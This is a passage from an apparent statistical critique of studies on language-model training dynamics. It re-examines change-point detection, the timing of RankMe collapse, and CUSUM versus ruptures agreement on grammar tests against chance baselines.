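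The word counts also depend on each other. Every window has 21 words, so the number of incorrect words is 21 minus the number of correct ones, and both counts have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of its neighbours, that variance is 21p(1 − p), which gives a dispersion of 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.

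Hong and Hong interpret a swap like this as correct words becoming more regular while errors become random. An increase in the share of correct words would also produce the swap. The KL divergence also depends only on p in this model, so it adds no independent evidence of a change in regularity. But a steady increase in p doesn't explain their report that the dispersion of correct words briefly returns towards 1. That would require a temporary drop in p or errors that come in bursts.

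If the measurements contain only two independent signals, the chance of a coincidence is 0.066 even with the narrow band. The five seeds make it less likely that the pattern is specific to one run, but they don't provide five independent coincidences if the changes happen at the same times in every run. Pairing metrics across seeds could test this, but it would require knowing when each change happened in each seed, and the published curves are averages over seeds.

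### One change point with 14 possible positions

*The Ignition Index* measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes available across a language model's layers. At each layer, a simple classifier called a linear probe uses the model's activations to predict a property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across layers.

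Before collecting data, the study predicted that the index would jump during training when induction heads form. These are parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text. The study relies on previous work for when they form, at about step 2,000, and did not measure this in the same runs. The boundary at step 256 in Pythia-410M came from running PELT, the change-point algorithm of Killick and colleagues, on the index at 19 checkpoints. The study suggests that this boundary marks a separate, earlier phase of training.

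PELT could place the change at only 14 positions, because each segment had to contain at least three checkpoints and the second segment could therefore start anywhere from the fourth checkpoint to the seventeenth. Step 2,000 is the thirteenth checkpoint. With a tolerance of one checkpoint on either side, a change at step 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 would count as a match. If every position were equally likely, a match would occur by chance with probability 3/14, or about one time in five.

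The change at step 256 is three checkpoints too early to match. The weaker claim that it comes before induction heads would hold for a random position with probability 9/14, or 0.64, because nine of the 14 positions are before step 2,000. A random position is more likely than not to come first because these checkpoints are concentrated early in training.

There may have been even fewer possible positions for a change point. The study used the ruptures package, in which a *jump* setting of k allows changes only at multiples of k, according to ruptures' *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)*. The default is 5, according to ruptures' *pelt reference*. With that default, 19 checkpoints allow changes only after the fifth, tenth and fifteenth, at steps 8, 256 and 8,000. The paper doesn't report its jump setting, so the match with step 256 may be a coincidence. Rerunning PELT with a jump of 1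 would be an easy way to check.

The size of the change is also doubtful. The index averages 39.57 before the change and 66.02 after it, an increase of 67%. But it peaks near 300 at step 1,000, and the paper itself calls this peak a likely artefact of fitting curves to noisy data. If the second segment starts at step 256, it has ten checkpoints, and without the peak its average is

(10 × 66.02 − 300) / 9 = 40.0

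which is almost the same as before the change. The evidence for a transition therefore depends on one suspect measurement.

The study's controls are better than this result might suggest. The study preregistered four hypotheses and reports that three weren't confirmed in the predicted direction. When the probes were retrained with randomly shuffled labels, the index averaged 11.8, compared with 113.1 for real labels, so it does respond to linguistic structure in the finished models. This control doesn't test when a change happened during training, but running PELT on shuffled-label curves from the same 19 checkpoints would show how often, and where, it finds changes without any linguistic structure.

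### An early collapse before every hard task

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks, from copying symbols to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first step where accuracy reaches 50% and stays there for three consecutive checkpoints.

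The main geometric measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a network's internal representations effectively use. It comes from the singular values of the representations, which measure how far they spread in different directions. If pᵢ is each singular value divided by their sum, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In every model and on every task, it collapses between training steps 200 and 1,000, then recovers.

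Billa reports that the collapse comes before the network learns any of the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication). At the middle difficulty level, the six models acquired these three tasks between steps 2,600 and 6,900, so the collapse came first in all 18 cases. However, any fixed step up to 2,500 would also come first in all 18. Billa also classifies tasks as easy or hard by comparing when they are acquired with when the early changes in the network occur, so the hard tasks are late largely by definition.

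An appendix gives rates for five of the models that appear to cover all three difficulty levels. The following table compares them with a rule that always predicts step 1,000 without looking at the network:

| Model size (parameters) | Collapse comes before acquisition | Step 1,000 comes before acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 100% | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| 1.8 million | 100% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| 7.4 million | 100% | 9 of 9 (100%) |
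| 25.2 million | 89% | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| 85 million | 89% | 8 of 9 (89%) |

The fixed step does exactly as well as RankMe, so the success rate is no evidence that RankMe carries information about when a network will learn a hard task.

All the collapses happen at nearly the same time, so they are closer to one event than to 18. Billa searches for the lowest RankMe value in the first 10,000 steps, and one random step from that range, shared by all 18 cases, would precede every acquisition 26% of the time. Drawing a separate random step for each case would make the result look much more impressive. Each step would come before a middle-level acquisition 43% of the time on average, so 18 successes out of 18 would seem almost impossible by chance.

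The search range also guarantees some successes. Of the 52 hard cases that the models eventually acquired, across all difficulty levels, eight were acquired after step 10,000. In those eight, the lowest value had to come before acquisition because the search covered only the first 10,000 steps.

Billa estimates that the experiment's 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size contain about 48 independent observations across all eight tasks, because each task's difficulty levels are related. Only 18 of the 48 involve hard tasks, and the shared timing of the collapse leaves even less independent evidence for the claim that the collapse comes first.

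#### What the success rate leaves out

The success rate is a form of recall because it measures the share of acquisitions that had a collapse before them. It doesn't count false alarms, which are collapses that no acquisition follows. The smallest model never acquired the hardest multiplication task, and Billa excludes this case from the rate even though RankMe collapses on all tasks.

On a logical deduction task, RankMe collapsed to its lowest point at step 32 in two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-410M. The larger model's accuracy rose to 50% by step 143,000, while the smaller model's peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa reports a gap of about 49,000 steps between this collapse and the emergence of the ability in the larger model, but RankMe collapsed just as early in the smaller model, which showed no lasting improvement.

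Billa also tested four other measures on hard tasks in the smallest algorithmic model. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the rank of the gradient covariance, which measures how varied the gradients are, each came first in all 8 cases. Billa prefers RankMe because both were noisy. The effective rank of the gradients came first in only 3 cases.

The LLC got no rate because Billa found no distinct event in its curve. According to the text, the LLC peaks around step 400 and then declines. If that peak had counted as an event, the LLC would also have scored 8 of 8, because the model first acquired a hard task at step 1,600. In one figure caption, Billa instead describes the LLC as rising with accuracy on modular arithmetic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RankMe is a better early signal than the LLC.

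#### Controls and possible tests of the link

Billa checked the result with accuracy thresholds from 30% to 70%, with longer required periods of success, and with more widely spaced checkpoints. The collapse still preceded every hard task. With three seeds, it came first in all 54 middle-level cases. These checks show that the order is repeatable, but they don't test whether the events are connected, because the collapse stays early and the hard tasks stay late.

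Billa tested whether the lowest value of RankMe predicts the order in which networks learn tasks. This value distinguished easy tasks from hard ones in 93% of comparisons, but was no better than chance at ordering the tasks within either group.

An intervention could give stronger evidence than timing alone. Billa froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps to see how disrupting the collapse would affect learning. Freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another seed, both interventions delayed it. Billa concludes that the experiment doesn't provide reliable causal evidence.

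Cross-seed pairing could also test the timing directly. If the collapse influences when a network learns a hard task, seeds with later collapses might also learn the task later. Three seeds are too few to tell, but ten or more would make this a useful test.

### Two rules applied to 67 grammar tests

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* follows one language model for 30,800 training steps, tests it on 67 types of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, and applies two change-point rules to the same curves. One rule, CUSUM, looks for shifts in the average by picking the checkpoint with the largest difference between the averages before and after it. The other rule uses ruptures.

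The published tables list both dates for every test, so their agreement can be scored. Because each rule gives exactly one date per test, precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of tests where the dates match. Shuffling the ruptures dates among the 67 tests gives the chance level, much like pairing detectors across seeds.

| Tolerance | Tests with a match | Expected after shuffling | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
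| ±1,000 steps | 2 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Factor of 2 | 6 | 5.1 | 0.09 |
| ±5,000 steps | 31 | 23.8 | 0.46 |

At the first two tolerances, the rules agree hardly more often than chance would predict. At ±5,000 steps they agree more often than that, since shuffling produces 31 or more matches only about twice in 1,000 tries. The p-value is still below 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction for the three tolerances. Some agreement is expected because both rules analyse the same gap in predictions. The agreement at ±5,000 steps is also very loose, since a window that size can cover almost a third of the run.

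The p-value is probably too small because many of the tests are closely related. Eight of them check whether words such as "this" or "these" agree with the nouns that follow. Ruptures puts the change at step 6,850 in all eight, while CUSUM puts it at step 20,000 in seven and at 28,000 in the other. Each rule is consistent across these similar tests, but their results differ by at least 13,150 steps.

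Part of the disagreement may come from how CUSUM works. It placed the change at or before step 2,300 in 41 tests, at or after step 13,000 in 22, and in between in only four. The paper's version doesn't adjust for the number of checkpoints on each side of a possible change. An average over two or three checkpoints is noisy, so large differences between the averages before and after are more likely near the ends of the curve. With 40 checkpoints of independent noise, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.3 times as large after the second checkpoint as at the midpoint. The paper excludes a small fraction of checkpoints at the edges, but this doesn't remove the bias from the rest.

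By contrast, all 67 ruptures dates lie between steps 3,450 and 9,750, and they take only five different values. A jump setting that skipped most checkpoints could explain this, although the paper doesn't report the setting. If so, some matches and mismatches depend more on the dates available to the rule than on the model's learning.

#### The comparison between groups

The paper also claims that timing differs across three groups of tests. The average CUSUM date is 7,351 for tests where the model prefers the correct sentences from early in training, 5,542 for tests where it prefers the incorrect ones throughout, and 20,367 for tests where it starts with the wrong preference and later corrects it. The paper reports that these differences are significant, with p = 0.0006 in an analysis of variance and p = 0.0026 in a rank-based test.

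These tests rule out random variation between equivalent groups, but the groups weren't equivalent to begin with, because the paper assigned them using the sign of the same prediction gap early and late in training. Curves whose sign reverses are likely to have later change points than curves whose sign doesn't, even if the grammar itself makes no difference. The average dates from ruptures are also much closer together, at 6,234, 6,798 and 6,994.

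The paper uses CUSUM as its main method partly because CUSUM separated the groups more clearly. That choice makes the difference between groups look more convincing than it is. A fair permutation test would repeat both the assignment to groups and the choice of detector for every shuffle.

#### The claimed match with attention weights

The paper also measures the weights that control attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different words. These weights start to differ between layers around steps 4,000–6,000, which the paper describes as coinciding with the change points in the grammar tests.

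The CUSUM dates don't support this. None of the 67 falls between steps 4,000 and 6,000, although about four would if the dates were spread evenly over the run. Ruptures detects 24 changes in that range, all at step 4,900. If its five observed dates were equally likely, about 13 would fall there by chance. The excess could reflect a real change, but it comes from related tests in a single run and from ruptures, which isn't the paper's main method.
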